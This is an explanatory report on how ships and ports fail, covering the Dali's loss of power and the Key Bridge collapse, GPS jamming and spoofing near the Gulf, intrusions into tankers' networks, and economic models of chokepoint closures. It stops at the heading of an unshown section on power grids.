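A ship that loses its controls keeps moving. The container ship Dali, which displaced about 112,000 tonnes, was leaving Baltimore at 8.9 knots (about 16 km/h) when it lost electrical power on 26 March 2024. Four minutes and nine seconds later, it struck a pier of the Francis Scott Key Bridge at 6.4 knots. The bridge collapsed, killing six road workers.

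A ship can also lose its position, when its engine and rudder work normally but its officers don't know where it is or are wrong about it. This has become common near war zones, where armed forces interfere with satellite signals to confuse drones. Investigators had the Dali's machinery, recordings and crew to examine, so the evidence on it is much better than the evidence on ships that may have gone astray because of interference.

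### How the Dali lost power twice

*Contact of Containership Dali with Francis Scott Key Bridge* (2025), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), gives the fullest account. The ship's generators fed a high-voltage switchboard. A transformer reduced the voltage for most other equipment, including the lights, the steering pumps and the pumps that cooled the main engine. A second transformer stood by as a spare.

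The trouble began with a signal wire in the main switchboard. The wire's label, a plastic sleeve, covered the collar at its tip and made the tip too thick to fit fully into its terminal. At 01:25:00 the wire lost contact, a breaker opened, and the ship's low-voltage system lost power. The NTSB thinks an infrared inspection might have found the loose connection earlier.

Eight seconds later the main engine stopped. The engine itself had no fault, but its cooling pumps had lost power, and the control system shut it down because the water pressure was low. The bridge team could have cancelled the shutdown by pressing a button within six seconds of the alarm. But the ship was blacked out and many other alarms were sounding, and the NTSB considers it unrealistic to expect that anyone would have done so. The automatic shutdown protected the engine but endangered the ship. Without it, the engine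 would have kept turning at about slow ahead until it ran out of fuel or the second blackout occurred. The arrangement met the classification standards in force when the ship was built.

An electrician in the engine control room identified the failure and closed two breakers by hand, which restored low-voltage power after 58 seconds. The NTSB calls this response timely. If the crew had left the breakers in automatic mode, the spare transformer would have taken over in about ten seconds, but neither the regulations nor the ship's manager, Synergy, specified which mode to use.

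A fuel shortage caused the second blackout. The two running generators were getting fuel from a flushing pump, which the builders had installed to clean the pipes during maintenance. It had no standby pump and did not restart by itself after a power cut. When the electrician restored power, the pump stayed off, the generators ran short of fuel, and at 01:27:04 the power management system disconnected them. A third generator started and connected itself within three seconds, but this did little for the ship because the breakers to the low-voltage side had opened again and somebody had to close them.

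| System | Why it stopped | How it came back |
|---|---|---|
| Low-voltage power, first blackout | Loose wire opened a breaker | By hand, after 58 seconds |
| Main engine | Automatic shutdown on low cooling water pressure | Needed a manual restart; still off at impact |
| Emergency power | Its normal low-voltage supply failed | Automatically, after 70 seconds; the rules allow 45 |
| Generators' fuel pump | Lost low-voltage power | By hand, two decks down, after nearly three minutes |
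| High-voltage power, second blackout | Generators short of fuel | Automatically, within 3 seconds |
| Low-voltage power, second blackout | Breakers opened again | By hand, after 32 seconds |
| Bow thruster | Its auxiliary pumps lost power | Not restarted |

The crew had relied on the flushing pump for at least seven months. They believed the proper pumps and pipes held fuel that broke emission rules in some areas, and cleaning the system would have taken days. The proper pumps would have restarted on their own, so the ship would probably not have lost power a second time. The same weakness had blacked out the ship in port the day before the accident. Synergy monitored the ship's equipment remotely and was in touch with the crew at least daily, but its managers did not know about the pump.

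### Why the crew could not stop it

When the lights went out, the pilot asked whether the ship still had steering. The second mate and the helmsman told him it did, although none of the three steering pumps had power. After the pumps regained power, the rudder moved but had little effect, because at low speed a rudder depends on the stream of water from the propeller.

The ship was also passing the mouth of a side channel. In a dredged channel, water pressure builds up between the bow and the bank on each side, and the two pressures normally balance. Here the right side had deep water instead of a bank, so the pressure from the left pushed the bow to the right. By 01:27:23 the ship was 14 degrees off course, heading for a pier only 200 feet outside the channel.

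The pilot also ordered the anchor down about two minutes before impact, but the brake did not open at first, and the chain ran out only ten seconds before the ship hit. He asked for the bow thruster, which had no power and does not work above 5 knots even with power. He called for a tug, which was 3.5 nautical miles away and would have taken 16 minutes to reach the ship.

His most useful act was a seven-second phone call asking for somebody to close the bridge. Police happened to be at both ends because of roadworks, and they stopped the traffic 48 seconds before the collision. Nobody warned the road crew, who were on a break in their vehicles. The NTSB thinks the crew might have had time to drive to a part of the bridge that survived if somebody had called them when the police got their instructions.

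### A bridge built for smaller ships

When the Key Bridge opened in 1977, fenders of timber and crushable concrete surrounded its two main piers, and four concrete-filled steel cylinders stood in the water nearby to stop or deflect a stray ship. In 1980 a container ship called the Blue Nagoya lost steering about 600 yards away and ran into the same pier that the Dali later hit. The fender stopped the Blue Nagoya, which displaced about a tenth as much as the Dali, and the bridge's owner rebuilt the fender to the original design.

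The Dali passed the cylinders without touching them and hit the pier with a force that the NTSB estimates at more than four times what the pier could withstand. Bridge inspectors had rated the pier protection as in place and working properly, but they were checking its condition, and a fender in perfect condition can still be far too weak for a modern ship. Since 1991, the American association of state highway officials has recommended a separate method for estimating how likely a ship is to bring a bridge down. The Maryland Transportation Authority never applied it to the Key Bridge. When the NTSB did, it found a risk almost 30 times the association's threshold.

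The NTSB listed 68 other bridges that may never have had such an assessment based on recent traffic. It asked their 30 owners to do the calculation, and 20 either found a bridge above the threshold or had not finished. Replacing the Key Bridge will cost an estimated $4.3 billion to $5.2 billion, and the wreckage kept the main channel from fully reopening for eleven weeks.

### How jamming and spoofing work

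A satellite receiver calculates position from time. Each satellite broadcasts its location and the moment of transmission, and the receiver turns the signal's travel time into a distance. For satellite i:

ρᵢ = |x − sᵢ| + c·b

Here ρᵢ is the measured distance, sᵢ is the satellite's location, x is the receiver's location, c is the speed of light and b is the error in the receiver's clock. The three coordinates of x and the clock error b make four unknowns, so the receiver needs at least four satellites to solve for them. Solving for b also gives the receiver the exact time. The timing must be precise, because an error of a millionth of a second changes a measured distance by 300 metres.

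Jamming easily drowns out GPS signals because they are faint. In *GPS is getting jammed in the Strait of Hormuz*, Jacobs compares them to the power of a 20-watt bulb spread over the whole Earth, and modest equipment can stop receivers from working several miles away. The crew will normally notice because the position disappears or an alarm sounds.

Spoofing is harder to do well. The attacker transmits imitation signals, timed so that the receiver calculates a false position that may look normal. Much of the spoofing that affects ships around the Gulf is crude. *Ships and planes are vulnerable to GPS jamming* (Hunt, 2026) describes vessels that appeared to be at airports or at a nuclear power plant. No officer would believe such a position for long. A false position a few hundred metres from the true one is more dangerous because it looks plausible.

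gCaptain's *Near Grounding Incident in Great Barrier Reef Attributed to GPS Malfunction* shows how one wrong position spreads through a bridge. No one interfered with the signals in this case. One of the ship's three GPS units began to give false positions, probably because of a faulty antenna, and these appeared on the electronic chart, the radars and AIS. The ship came within 200 metres of Bond Reef, which ships normally clear by about 1,500. The pilot noticed because a navigation light ashore, which shows different colours in different directions, was showing red. An alert from the ship's own equipment came after that. Two good receivers were on board all along, but with spoofing there might have been none, since all three would have been receiving the same false signals.

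If the autopilot is following a track, a false position also takes the ship off course. If spoofing shifts the displayed position 300 metres north, the autopilot will steer south until the display shows the ship back on its track. The ship will then run 300 metres south of its track while the chart shows it on track.

A ship with a wrong position broadcasts it over AIS to other ships, including those whose own receivers are working. Radar still shows where nearby ships are, because it measures range and bearing directly, but an officer may see a ship's radar echo in one place and its AIS symbol in another and have to decide which to believe. A planned successor to AIS with authenticated messages would not fix this, because a ship misled about its own position would send an authentic message containing the wrong position.

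Ships also use satellites to keep time. AIS sets take turns transmitting on shared radio channels, in slots of about 27 milliseconds. They normally get their timing from satellites but can fall back on timing from other stations. Other equipment timestamps its records using satellite time, so false time can make an accident harder to reconstruct. Lee Willcox-Jones, a satellite specialist, told a British parliamentary hearing that people do not necessarily understand how much they rely on this timing, according to The National's *Ship captains told to refresh navigation skills as Iran steps up jamming* (2026).

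### MSC Antonia and Front Eagle

Two accidents in 2025 are often cited as examples of what interference can do. In the first, the container ship MSC Antonia ran aground on 10 May near the Eliza Shoals, close to the Saudi port of Jeddah. The day before, UK Maritime Trade Operations (UKMTO), a British naval office that warns merchant ships, had reported that ships in the Red Sea were losing satellite navigation for hours at a time, according to gCaptain.

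Windward, a company that sells ship-tracking analysis, concluded that spoofing probably caused the grounding of the MSC Antonia (Schuler, 2025, *GPS Spoofing Suspected in Containership's Grounding Near Jeddah Port*). Another tracking company, Pole Star Global, agreed, but the ship's operator, MSC, has not publicly confirmed it, according to Inside GNSS's *MSC Antonia Grounding in the Red Sea Attributed to Suspected GNSS Spoofing*. The Maritime Executive's *MSC Containership Aground in Red Sea is a Possible Victim* (2025) treated interference as speculation.

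The tracking companies worked mainly from the positions that the ship broadcast. An erratic track is good evidence that something disturbed the ship's receiver, but it does not show what the officers saw on their displays, whether they believed it, or whether they were also using radar. Spoofing is a plausible cause, perhaps the most likely one, but confirming it would require the ship's voyage recorder and the crew's account.

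The case of the Front Eagle is weaker. This tanker, carrying about two million barrels of crude oil, collided with another tanker, the Adalynn, in the Gulf of Oman early on 17 June. Both caught fire, and the coast guard of the United Arab Emirates rescued the Adalynn's 24 crew. Inside GNSS's *GNSS Interference in Ship Collision, Fires, Grounding* reports that the Front Eagle turned sharply right just before the collision, and that there was interference in the area at the time.

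Windward's *GPS Jamming Falsely Placed VLCC Front Eagle in Iran Prior to Collision* describes sustained interference before the accident. But Lloyd's List reports that the ship's own AIS signal was disturbed on 15 June, more than 24 hours before the collision. The Front Eagle's operator, Frontline, called the collision a navigational incident unrelated to the conflict between Iran and Israel. Shipping Australia (2025) reports that UKMTO also saw no sign of hostile activity. Neither statement quite rules out interference, since it can mislead a ship that isn't under attack.

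Even so, a false position does not by itself explain a sudden turn towards a ship that should have been visible on radar and by its lights. A misjudged manoeuvre would be a simpler explanation. Rudder orders and radar images from both ships would help settle the question, though the Adalynn's may be hard to get. Frontline could not find a way to contact the Adalynn's owner, according to The Maritime Executive's *Barstad* (2025).

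### Counting ships around Hormuz

Interference became much more widespread when the United States and Israel began striking Iran on 28 February 2026. Counts vary by source and by what is being counted.

| Period in 2026 | Count | Who counted or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February | More than 1,100 ships in Gulf waters | Windward |
| 28 February to 3 March | 1,735 events affecting 655 ships | Lloyd's List Intelligence |
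| From 28 February to early March | At least 1,000 ships | Starboard Maritime Intelligence |
| June | 970 ships a day | Willcox-Jones, at the British hearing |

The first two figures come from Hunt, who says a typical event lasted three to four hours. Starboard's figure comes from The Insider's *At least 1,000 civilian ships in the Persian Gulf*, and the most recent figure comes from The National. No daily count seems to be available for the autumn, but on 24 September JMIC (2026), a naval information centre that advises merchant ships in the region, still described interference as recurring.

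Willcox-Jones's figure of 970 ships a day in the Strait of Hormuz probably includes ships at anchor and in the surrounding waters, with the same ship counted again each day. They can hardly all have been passing through, because the war had cut traffic to a fraction of its usual level, and US naval data in the JMIC advisory showed about 30 transits a day in late September. The distinction matters for the risk, because a moving ship with a false position may hit something, while an anchored one is mostly a nuisance to its neighbours.

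It is also unclear who is doing the jamming. The National names Iran as the main source, while The Insider's analysts say that the United Arab Emirates and Qatar may be jamming too. Jamming is a cheap defence against drones, and merchant ships are usually not the intended targets.

The number of accidents blamed on interference is small compared with these figures. Most crews evidently cope by using radar and looking out of the window, or by waiting at anchor. Britain's Maritime and Coastguard Agency has nevertheless told shipping companies to make sure their ships can navigate without GPS. Officers also need to notice in time that a display is wrong, which is a separate problem from knowing how to respond.

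### The tankers near Gibraltar

In August 2026, intruders broke into the computer networks of two tankers bound for the United States. One was the VL Prosperity, a 1,093-foot crude oil carrier sailing from Egypt to Galveston, Texas. The Gibraltar Chronicle's *US investigates alleged cyberattacks on tankers in Strait of Gibraltar* names the other as the Kohaku, which carries liquefied petroleum gas.

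US officials have confirmed the intrusions but few other details. A team from the Coast Guard and the FBI boarded one ship on 21 August, and the FBI says a second boarding took place on 24 August. The Coast Guard referred only to the first, and neither agency explained the difference, according to MarineLink's *U.S. Bound Tankers Hacked, says USCG* (2026). Rear Admiral Amy Grable, who heads the Coast Guard's cyber command, said in CBS News' *Coast Guard and FBI boarded 2 energy tankers due to cyberattacks* that the team found malicious activity but no evidence that the ship had become unsafe to navigate. Greig's *Coast Guard, FBI boarded tanker after attack by 'foreign cyber actors'* (2026) reports that the Coast Guard also had no reports of operational disruption. The Coast Guard blamed "foreign cyber actors" without naming a country.

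On 20 August the Iranian state news agency Mehr published a much more alarming version. It quoted an unnamed crew member of the VL Prosperity, who claimed that hackers had reduced the flow of cooling water to the engine, increased its speed and interfered with its fuel system. Mehr also claimed that the ship lost communications for 30 hours. The Maritime Executive's *USCG and FBI Investigate Cyberattacks on US-Bound Tankers* reports that Tasnim, another Iranian agency, published the same account, but both agencies relied on the same anonymous sailor, so Tasnim's report does not corroborate Mehr's. The full headline of TechRadar's *FBI confirms two Texas-bound oil tankers hit by hackers* presents the engine claim as confirmed by the FBI, but the article attributes it only to Mehr.

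Rob Lee, who runs the industrial security company Dragos, told CBS News that the technical details were realistic, which makes the story possible. But anyone who knows ships' engines could have supplied them, and Iranian state media have an obvious reason to exaggerate. US officials say the tanker slowed near Gibraltar around the time of the attack, which could mean that someone had interfered with the engine or that a cautious master slowed down after losing communications. US officials may have reasons to play the matter down, but the ship crossed the Atlantic afterwards, and its manager says the authorities cleared it for normal operations. The available evidence supports the claim that someone broke into the ship's networks, but does not establish that anyone reached the engine.

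Grable worried most that an intruder might get from a ship's office computers to its propulsion or navigation systems. About 300 vessels a day pass through the Strait of Gibraltar, so a large tanker out of control there would soon be close to other ships.

### One supplier for a whole fleet

In 2025 hackers attacked Iranian ships through the company that provided their satellite communications. A group called Lab Dookhtegan, which opposes the Iranian government, claimed in March to have cut off 116 ships belonging to Iran's national tanker company and its main cargo line. In August it claimed another 64, including 39 tankers, and said it had got in through Fanava, an Iranian technology company that served both fleets. These numbers are the attackers' own and may be too high.

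Breaking into 64 ships one at a time would be slow, and the first few attacks would alert the others. An intruder could disable all their satellite terminals at once through a supplier that manages them from one place. Owners who had bought a spare terminal for each ship could still have lost both if the same supplier managed them.

A conventional ship can sail without satellite communications. The crew still has the engine, the rudder and short-range radio, and mainly loses contact with the owner, weather forecasts and, in some emergencies, the quickest way to call for help. If an attack cut satellite communications to a ship steered from shore, its operators would lose control of it.

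### How much time a crew has

Whether a failure becomes an accident depends largely on a comparison of times. The crew has to notice the problem and correct it before the ship covers the distance to the nearest hazard:

t(notice) + t(correct) < d / v

Here d is the distance to the hazard and v is the ship's speed towards it. The Dali's crew noticed the failure at once and, at a distance of 3,200 feet, had 249 seconds. They regained steering after 58 seconds, but restarting the engine would have taken longer than they had. A ship drifting towards land at 2 knots from 30 nautical miles away has 15 hours. That is usually enough, though the NTSB notes that recovery from a full blackout can take anything from minutes to days, depending on the cause and on the parts and skills aboard.

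When a ship's position is false, the crew may not notice until it is too late to respond. How large an error must be to matter also depends on where the ship is. In the middle of the channel, the Dali had about 270 feet (80 metres) of water between its hull and the bank on either side. An error of 100 metres there could put a ship aground, while in mid-ocean it makes no difference. At Bond Reef, the ship still had 200 metres left when the pilot saw the red light. A ship travelling at 12 knots covers that distance in about half a minute.

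In a channel, a tug can give the crew another way to control the ship while the engineers look for the fault. Two tugs had helped the Dali leave its berth, and one was a type built to escort moving ships. The pilots released both at the usual place, about 17 minutes before the blackout.

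## How far does a stoppage at a port or strait spread?

Ships keep arriving while a port is closed, so when it reopens it has to serve the ships that waited as well as the new ones. It can clear the backlog only with its spare capacity, so a three-day stoppage can disrupt a busy port for weeks. Ships also carry part of the delay to their next ports. At a strait or canal, the harm depends on whether ships have another route and whether buyers can get the same goods elsewhere.

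### How long a backlog lasts

Suppose a port can serve C ships a day and normally serves a share r of that number. If it closes for D days, r·C·D ships collect outside. After it reopens, it serves C ships a day while r·C new ones arrive, so the queue shrinks by (1 − r)·C ships a day. Dividing the queue by that rate gives the time needed to clear it:

t = rD / (1 − r)

Whatever its size, a port that normally uses 80 per cent of its capacity and closes for three days needs 12 days to clear the backlog. A port that normally uses 90 per cent needs 27 days, because it has slightly more ships waiting and only half as much spare capacity.

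If staff can work by hand, for example from paper lists, at a share m of capacity during the stoppage, fewer ships collect and the recovery time falls to (r − m)D / (1 − r). With manual work at 30 per cent of capacity, the port that needed 12 days to recover needs 7.5.

The total time that ships spend waiting grows with the square of the stoppage's length. The queue grows steadily during the stoppage and shrinks steadily afterward, so the total wait is r·C·D² / [2(1 − r)] ship-days, where C is the number of ships the port can serve per day, r is the share of that capacity normally used, and D is the length of the stoppage in days. For a port that can serve ten ships a day and normally serves eight, a one-day closure causes 20 ship-days of waiting and a three-day closure causes 180.

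These calculations assume that ships arrive at a steady rate, that none go elsewhere, and that the port works at full capacity from reopening until the queue clears. In practice, the queue can clear faster or more slowly. If a quarter of the ships due during the closure went to other ports, the 12 days would become 9. But a full yard slows the cranes, and people can't work overtime for weeks. If capacity after reopening is no greater than normal arrivals, the queue never clears. The months of delays at Durban are what one would expect of a port with almost no spare capacity.

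### Suez, the Red Sea and Hormuz

Three recent closures show the effects of losing a passage. Accident or armed conflict, rather than a failure of automation, caused them, so they do not show how likely software is to cause a closure.

In March 2021 the container ship Ever Given ran aground in the Suez Canal and blocked it for about six days, and queues formed at both ends. The canal carries close to an eighth of world seaborne trade, according to Veetil and Vemmarath's *Macroeconomic Risks from Maritime Trade Disruptions* (2026).

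*Systemic impacts of disruptions at maritime chokepoints* (Verschuur, Lumma and Hall, 2025) counts each day of delay as a loss of 1 per cent of the goods' value. Goods due on the first day of the blockage waited six days, those due on the second waited five, and so on, which adds up to a loss of 21 per cent of the value of one day's trade. The paper's trade figures for 2022 imply that about $5 billion of goods pass through the canal each day. On these assumptions, the blockage would have held up about $30 billion of goods and cost roughly $1 billion. This estimate excludes the time needed to clear the queue and any losses from factories that stopped for lack of parts.

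The Red Sea disruption lasted much longer. From 2023 to 2025, Houthi rebels in Yemen attacked ships near the Bab el-Mandeb strait, at the sea's southern end, and many carriers sent their ships around the Cape of Good Hope. Container ship transits fell by roughly 90 per cent at the lowest point, but tankers kept nearly half of the route's oil moving, as Veetil and Vemmarath note. Insurance premiums for ships that still used the strait were 0.6 to 2 per cent of the combined value of ship and cargo, or $1.2 million to $4 million on a total value of $200 million.

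The detour also raised prices on routes far from the Red Sea, because it tied up ships. Suppose a carrier runs a weekly service with a 12-week round trip, which requires 12 ships. The Cape route adds about 12 days each way, lengthening the round trip from 84 days to about 108. To offer the same service, the carrier now needs 16 ships and has to get the extra four from elsewhere.

Verschuur and colleagues compared container freight rates in 2023 and 2024 with the share of fleet capacity taken up by the Red Sea detours and a drought at the Panama Canal. A straight line fitted to the monthly figures accounted for 74 per cent of the variation in rates. They also cite an estimate that a rise of one standard deviation in shipping costs adds about 0.2 percentage points to inflation, and twice that in island economies.

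Ships had no detour around the Strait of Hormuz when it closed at the end of February 2026, because it is the only way out of the Persian Gulf by sea. An average of 95 ships a day had passed through in 2025, including 55 tankers, according to the Environmental Change Institute at Oxford. The number dropped below ten as insurers withdrew war-risk cover, and Veetil and Vemmarath put it at fewer than three a day in March. In late September, about 30 ships a day were passing through, still about a third of the 2025 average.

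Over the first five and a half months, the strait carried about a quarter of its usual oil. Saudi and Emirati pipelines to ports outside the strait carried about 2 million barrels a day more than before, equal to an eighth of the crude that used to cross it. The two fractions do not cover exactly the same cargo, but together they suggest that more than half of the usual oil had no way out.

### When ships can take the long way round

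A detour costs far less than the value of the cargo that takes it. Verschuur and colleagues estimated how much by studying 24 chokepoints and eight hazards: cyclones, droughts, earthquakes, piracy, terrorism, armed conflict within a country, conflict between countries, and accidents that block a channel. For each hazard at each chokepoint, they calculated the trade that it disrupts in an average year:

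expected trade disrupted = P · (T / 365) · S · D

Here P is the yearly probability of the event, T is the value of a year's trade through the passage, S is the share of traffic the event stops, and D is the event's length in days. The estimate for drought at Panama treats the drought of 2023–24 as typical. That drought cut traffic by a third for 250 days, and the estimate assumes one like it every 40 years. Multiplying 1/40 by 250/365 and by 1/3 gives about 0.6 per cent of the canal's yearly trade, or $4.3 billion.

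Across all hazards and passages, disrupted trade totals $192 billion a year, or 0.77 per cent of world trade. The expected loss is $10.7 billion, less than six cents per dollar of disrupted trade. It consists of delays, extra sailing costs, insurance, lost canal tolls and production that stops when firms run out of stock.

The loss is small mainly because most ships can take another route. In the calculation, ships detour if the closure will last longer than the detour takes, and otherwise they wait. The loss is about two cents per dollar of disrupted trade at the Taiwan Strait, where the detour is short, and about 21 cents at Hormuz.

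The paper's broad pattern is more trustworthy than any single figure, partly because some of the inputs are crude. In the calculation, every major shipping accident in the Suez Canal, the Panama Canal or the Bosporus blocks the passage for three days, though the Ever Given blocked Suez for twice as long and many accidents block nothing. The paper also gives two figures for the extra cost of higher freight rates, $3.4 billion a year in the results and $7.6 billion in the discussion. In November 2025 the researchers corrected an error in the countries' trade dependencies in their data record, *Maritime chokepoint dependencies and systemic risks* (2025), but did not say there whether the published results change.

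Devetak, Verschuur and Klimek (2026), in *Adaptive rerouting reshapes impacts of maritime chokepoint disruptions*, simulated 35,954 individual ships sailing between 1,651 ports. The model draws each ship's next port at random, using probabilities from the real voyages of ships with the same last two ports of call. The ship sails the shortest open route at 10 knots and joins a queue if the port is full. The researchers closed a canal by deleting it from the map for 1 to 50 days and let the ships reroute. They measured the loss in days of normal traffic, so a loss of 2 means the world's ports missed as many ship calls as they handle in two normal days.

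A 50-day closure of the Suez Canal reduced worldwide traffic by the equivalent of 2.2 normal days. On the worst day, arrivals worldwide were about 5 per cent below normal. A longer closure did not make the worst day much worse, because ships had already changed course. Each further day still reduced traffic by 3.0 per cent of a normal day's total, because ships on longer routes make fewer port calls.

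Rerouting also shifted some of the losses to distant ports. In a 30-day closure of the Panama Canal, ports near the canal lost fewer calls than their dependence on it would suggest, while Rotterdam, Shanghai and Singapore also lost some because ships delayed on one leg were late for the next. A simple count of the voyages that normally use a passage overstated the worldwide loss for the Strait of Malacca, where the detour is short, but understated it for Suez and Panama because it missed the calls lost later in a delayed ship's schedule.

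Simulated ships did better when they knew how long a closure would last. With Suez, Panama and Malacca closed for 50 days, announcing the reopening date at the start reduced the loss from 4.6 days to 3.8. Warning ships of the closure in advance, without a reopening date, reduced it only to 4.4. The benefit is probably smaller in reality, because simulated ships that aren't given a reopening date act as if the passage will never reopen. Still, the result suggests that a port operator with a broken system should give a realistic restart time, even if it is far off, rather than postpone it repeatedly as Charleston did.

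Devetak and colleagues tested the simulation against the Ever Given blockage by simulating a closure of the Suez Canal for six and a half days. Across ports, the simulated and actual changes in arrivals had a correlation of 0.65, where 1 would be a perfect match. That is respectable given how noisy port traffic is. But the simulation counts a tanker full of crude oil and a small coaster as one port call each, and it doesn't account for who needed the cargo.

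### When factories run short

A missing shipment may cost more than its value, because the buyer often cannot use its other inputs without it. Veetil and Vemmarath give the example of a Korean refinery that loses its crude oil from the Gulf. The refinery can fill only part of its orders, so a chemical plant that buys naphtha from it also runs short, even though none of the plant's direct purchases come through Hormuz.

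They calculated such losses with 2019 trade data for 4,350 industries, each in one country or group of countries. They first estimate how much cargo still arrives when ships take a detour. If a voyage of 10,000 nautical miles becomes one of 13,500, they assume that 10,000/13,500, or 74 per cent, of the cargo arrives. A fixed number of ships could deliver roughly this share if every trip took that much longer, so the rule makes sense if no spare ships are available. For Hormuz the share is zero, but they assume a tenth of the blocked trade gets through because some always does in real closures.

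Buyers and sellers then look for replacements among the trading partners they can still reach. No producer can sell more than it did before, prices stay fixed, and at least 30 per cent of the displaced trade finds no new partner within a year. Whatever is still missing reduces production. For each firm's bundle of inputs, the calculation uses

κ = 1 / Σ(αᵣ / θᵣ)

where αᵣ is the share of the firm's input spending that goes on input r and θᵣ is the fraction of the usual supply that arrives. Suppose a refinery spends half its input budget on crude, receives half the usual crude and gets everything else in full. On average it has 75 per cent of its inputs, but κ is 67 per cent. If it receives only a fifth of its crude, the average is 60 per cent and κ is 33 per cent, since most of the other inputs are useless without oil. The firm's workers and machinery soften the fall in output somewhat. It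 then fills a smaller share of every order, its customers run short in turn, and the calculation repeats until the figures settle.

Closing the Strait of Hormuz for a year would reduce world GDP by 2.8 per cent, according to one calculation, although the inputs that pass through it in a year are worth only about 1 per cent of world GDP. Firms that sell or buy through the strait would directly bear 0.6 percentage points of the loss, and the rest would reach other firms through their customers and suppliers. The United Arab Emirates would lose 32 per cent of its GDP, and South Korea about 10 per cent. Closing the Suez Canal would reduce world GDP by only 0.26 per cent, because much of the cargo would still arrive by way of the Cape of Good Hope.

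The 2.8 per cent estimate is a severe case. It leaves out oil reserves, although members of the International Energy Agency that import oil must hold stocks equal to at least 90 days of net imports. Counting the Saudi and Emirati pipelines would reduce the loss by up to half. With trade data from other years between 2011 and 2022, the estimate ranges from 2.0 to 5.2 per cent. A different rule for replacing lost trade would lower it to 1.01 per cent, but that rule lets some of the replacement trade pass through the closed strait, which is hard to defend for a physical closure.

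The calculation holds prices fixed, which is a more serious weakness. In it, Brunei loses 16 per cent of its GDP, although little of its trade passes through Hormuz, because the Asian refineries that buy its oil cut their orders when they run short of Gulf crude. In a real closure, those refineries would probably bid up the price of Brunei's oil, and Brunei might well gain. The calculation also understates some losses, because it omits finished goods for households, which a closure would stop too.

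### Why the estimates disagree

| Source | What the figure measures | Suez | Hormuz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verschuur and colleagues | Average yearly loss, allowing for how rarely disruptions happen | $2.0 billion | $0.4 billion |
| Devetak and colleagues | Worldwide port calls lost, in days of normal traffic | 2.2 (50-day closure) | 2.5 (56-day closure) |
| Veetil and Vemmarath | World GDP lost in a year-long closure | 0.26% | 2.8% |

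Suez is five times as costly as Hormuz by the first measure and about equally costly by the second, but Hormuz is eleven times as costly as Suez by the third. Much of the difference comes from what the researchers chose to count. Verschuur and colleagues multiply each loss by its probability, and for conflict between countries they took the probabilities from events between 1974 and 2014. This produces a low average loss for a passage that had rarely closed. The average of $0.4 billion a year for Hormuz is of little use for planning for a year like 2026, when the strait does close.

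Researchers also disagree about what happens after a cargo fails to arrive. Verschuur and colleagues count only the value of the imports that a firm lacks once its stocks run out. Veetil and Vemmarath follow the shortage to the firm's customers and suppliers, and estimate a loss larger than the value of the trade itself. They are probably right that the shortage spreads, but their estimate depends on how easily firms find substitutes over a year, and they concede that the evidence does not settle that. They also say that past closures, including the one in 2026, cannot be used to test their loss figures.

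Stocks and detours matter most in short closures. After a week, most refineries still have oil and most ships are only late, so losses are likely to stay well below the value of the delayed goods. After several months without a detour, stocks run out and missing inputs can account for most of the losses. The ship simulation shows part of this effect. Doubling the closure of Hormuz from 28 to 56 days more than tripled the loss of port calls, from 0.74 to 2.54 days, even though the ships knew the reopening date.

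### When several ports or passages stop at once

Neither of the two studies that tested closing several passages together found a runaway collapse. Devetak and colleagues found that each additional day with Suez, Panama and Malacca all closed reduced traffic by 7.7 per cent of a day's total. The figures for closing each passage alone add up to 7.3 per cent (the paper misprints the sum as 7.7). Over 50 days, the loss from closing all three together was slightly smaller than the sum of the losses from closing each alone.

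In Veetil and Vemmarath's calculation, the combined loss from closing several passages depends on whether they carry the same cargo. A ship from Asia to Europe normally passes through both Bab el-Mandeb and Suez, so once one is closed, closing the other stops little more traffic. Closing both along with Hormuz costs about 3 per cent of world GDP, a tenth less than the sum of the losses from closing each alone. The outlets of the Black Sea and the Baltic carry mostly different cargo, so the losses from closing them add up.

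A single event could close several chokepoints at once. Verschuur and colleagues treat disruptions as independent in their main estimate, but when they checked 10,000 simulated years of cyclones, 40 per cent of the storms that closed a chokepoint closed more than one. None of the eight hazards they studied involves software.

A shared software fault could be worse than these results suggest, because it could also disable the alternatives. With Suez, Panama and Malacca closed, ships in the simulation could still take longer routes, and every port kept working. In a simple example, five neighbouring ports can each serve ten ships a day and normally serve eight. If one closes for three days, the other four can each take two more ships a day, which is exactly enough for the eight that need a berth, so in principle no queue forms. Adding up the delays from five separate closures would therefore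 give zero. But if all five ports close at once for three days, 120 ships collect, the backlog takes 12 days to clear after they reopen, and ships spend a total of 900 ship-days waiting.

In practice, ports are imperfect substitutes for one another. A berth may be too shallow for a diverted ship, and a container unloaded at the wrong port still needs a truck and a customs release. But diversion helps when nearby terminals are working, as Maersk found in Rotterdam in 2017. Nagoya's terminals could not take over for one another because they all relied on the system that had failed.

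Such a fault is easier to imagine at ports than at straits. Terminals can use the same supplier's software or come to rely on the same AI model, but a natural strait has no control room whose failure would close it. Traffic there would stop only if ships' own systems failed or their owners kept them away.

The probability that a fault will close every port in a region for three days is also hard to estimate, because no such event is on record. Suppose it happened once in 20 years, a rate invented for illustration. By Verschuur and colleagues' formula, the expected disruption would be 1/20 × 3/365, or about 0.04 per cent of the region's yearly seaborne trade. Even if the rate were right, this small average would not show the 12 days of queues after each closure.

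A three-day stoppage is much shorter than the closures in the Red Sea or at Hormuz, and most firms' stocks would probably cover it. Firms that keep little stock and need parts to arrive on schedule would suffer first.

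## Do power, water and air traffic depend on automation in the same way?

Ports, power grids and water systems all rely on automated control, but they differ in how quickly a fault causes harm, how much they hold in reserve, whether people can do the work by hand, whether it is safe to stop, and how many sites share the same component. When a port loses its computers, the harm builds over hours as ships and trucks queue. A power grid can collapse in under a minute, while a town with full water tanks may not notice for half a day that its pumps have stopped.

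| Sector and case | Time from fault to harm | Reserves | Manual fallback | Is stopping safe? | Shared component |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Container port (Nagoya, 2023) | Hours to days | Customers' stocks | Slow; very hard at automated terminals | Mostly, because cargo can wait | One terminal system for the whole port |
| Ship near land (Dali, 2024) | Minutes | Distance to the nearest hazard | Crew restart equipment, if there is time | Only if the ship can anchor or drift | Satellite positioning (not a factor in this case) |
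| Power grid (2003, 2025) | Seconds to minutes once a cascade starts | A few seconds of energy in spinning generators | Before and after a cascade | No | The grid itself |
| Water supply (2026) | Hours | Tanks | Valves and pumps by hand, with enough staff | Until the tanks run low | One make of controller |
| Air traffic (2026) | Minutes in the air, hours on the ground | Aircraft fuel | Remaining radios and set procedures, for fewer flights | On the ground only | One network for 22 control centres |
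| Office computers (CrowdStrike, 2024) | Depends on the user | Spare computers with different software | Paper and telephone | Depends on what the computer does | One program on millions of computers |

The entries describe the usual case and are partly judgements. No official finding blames AI for any of these events.

### Why a grid can fail in seconds

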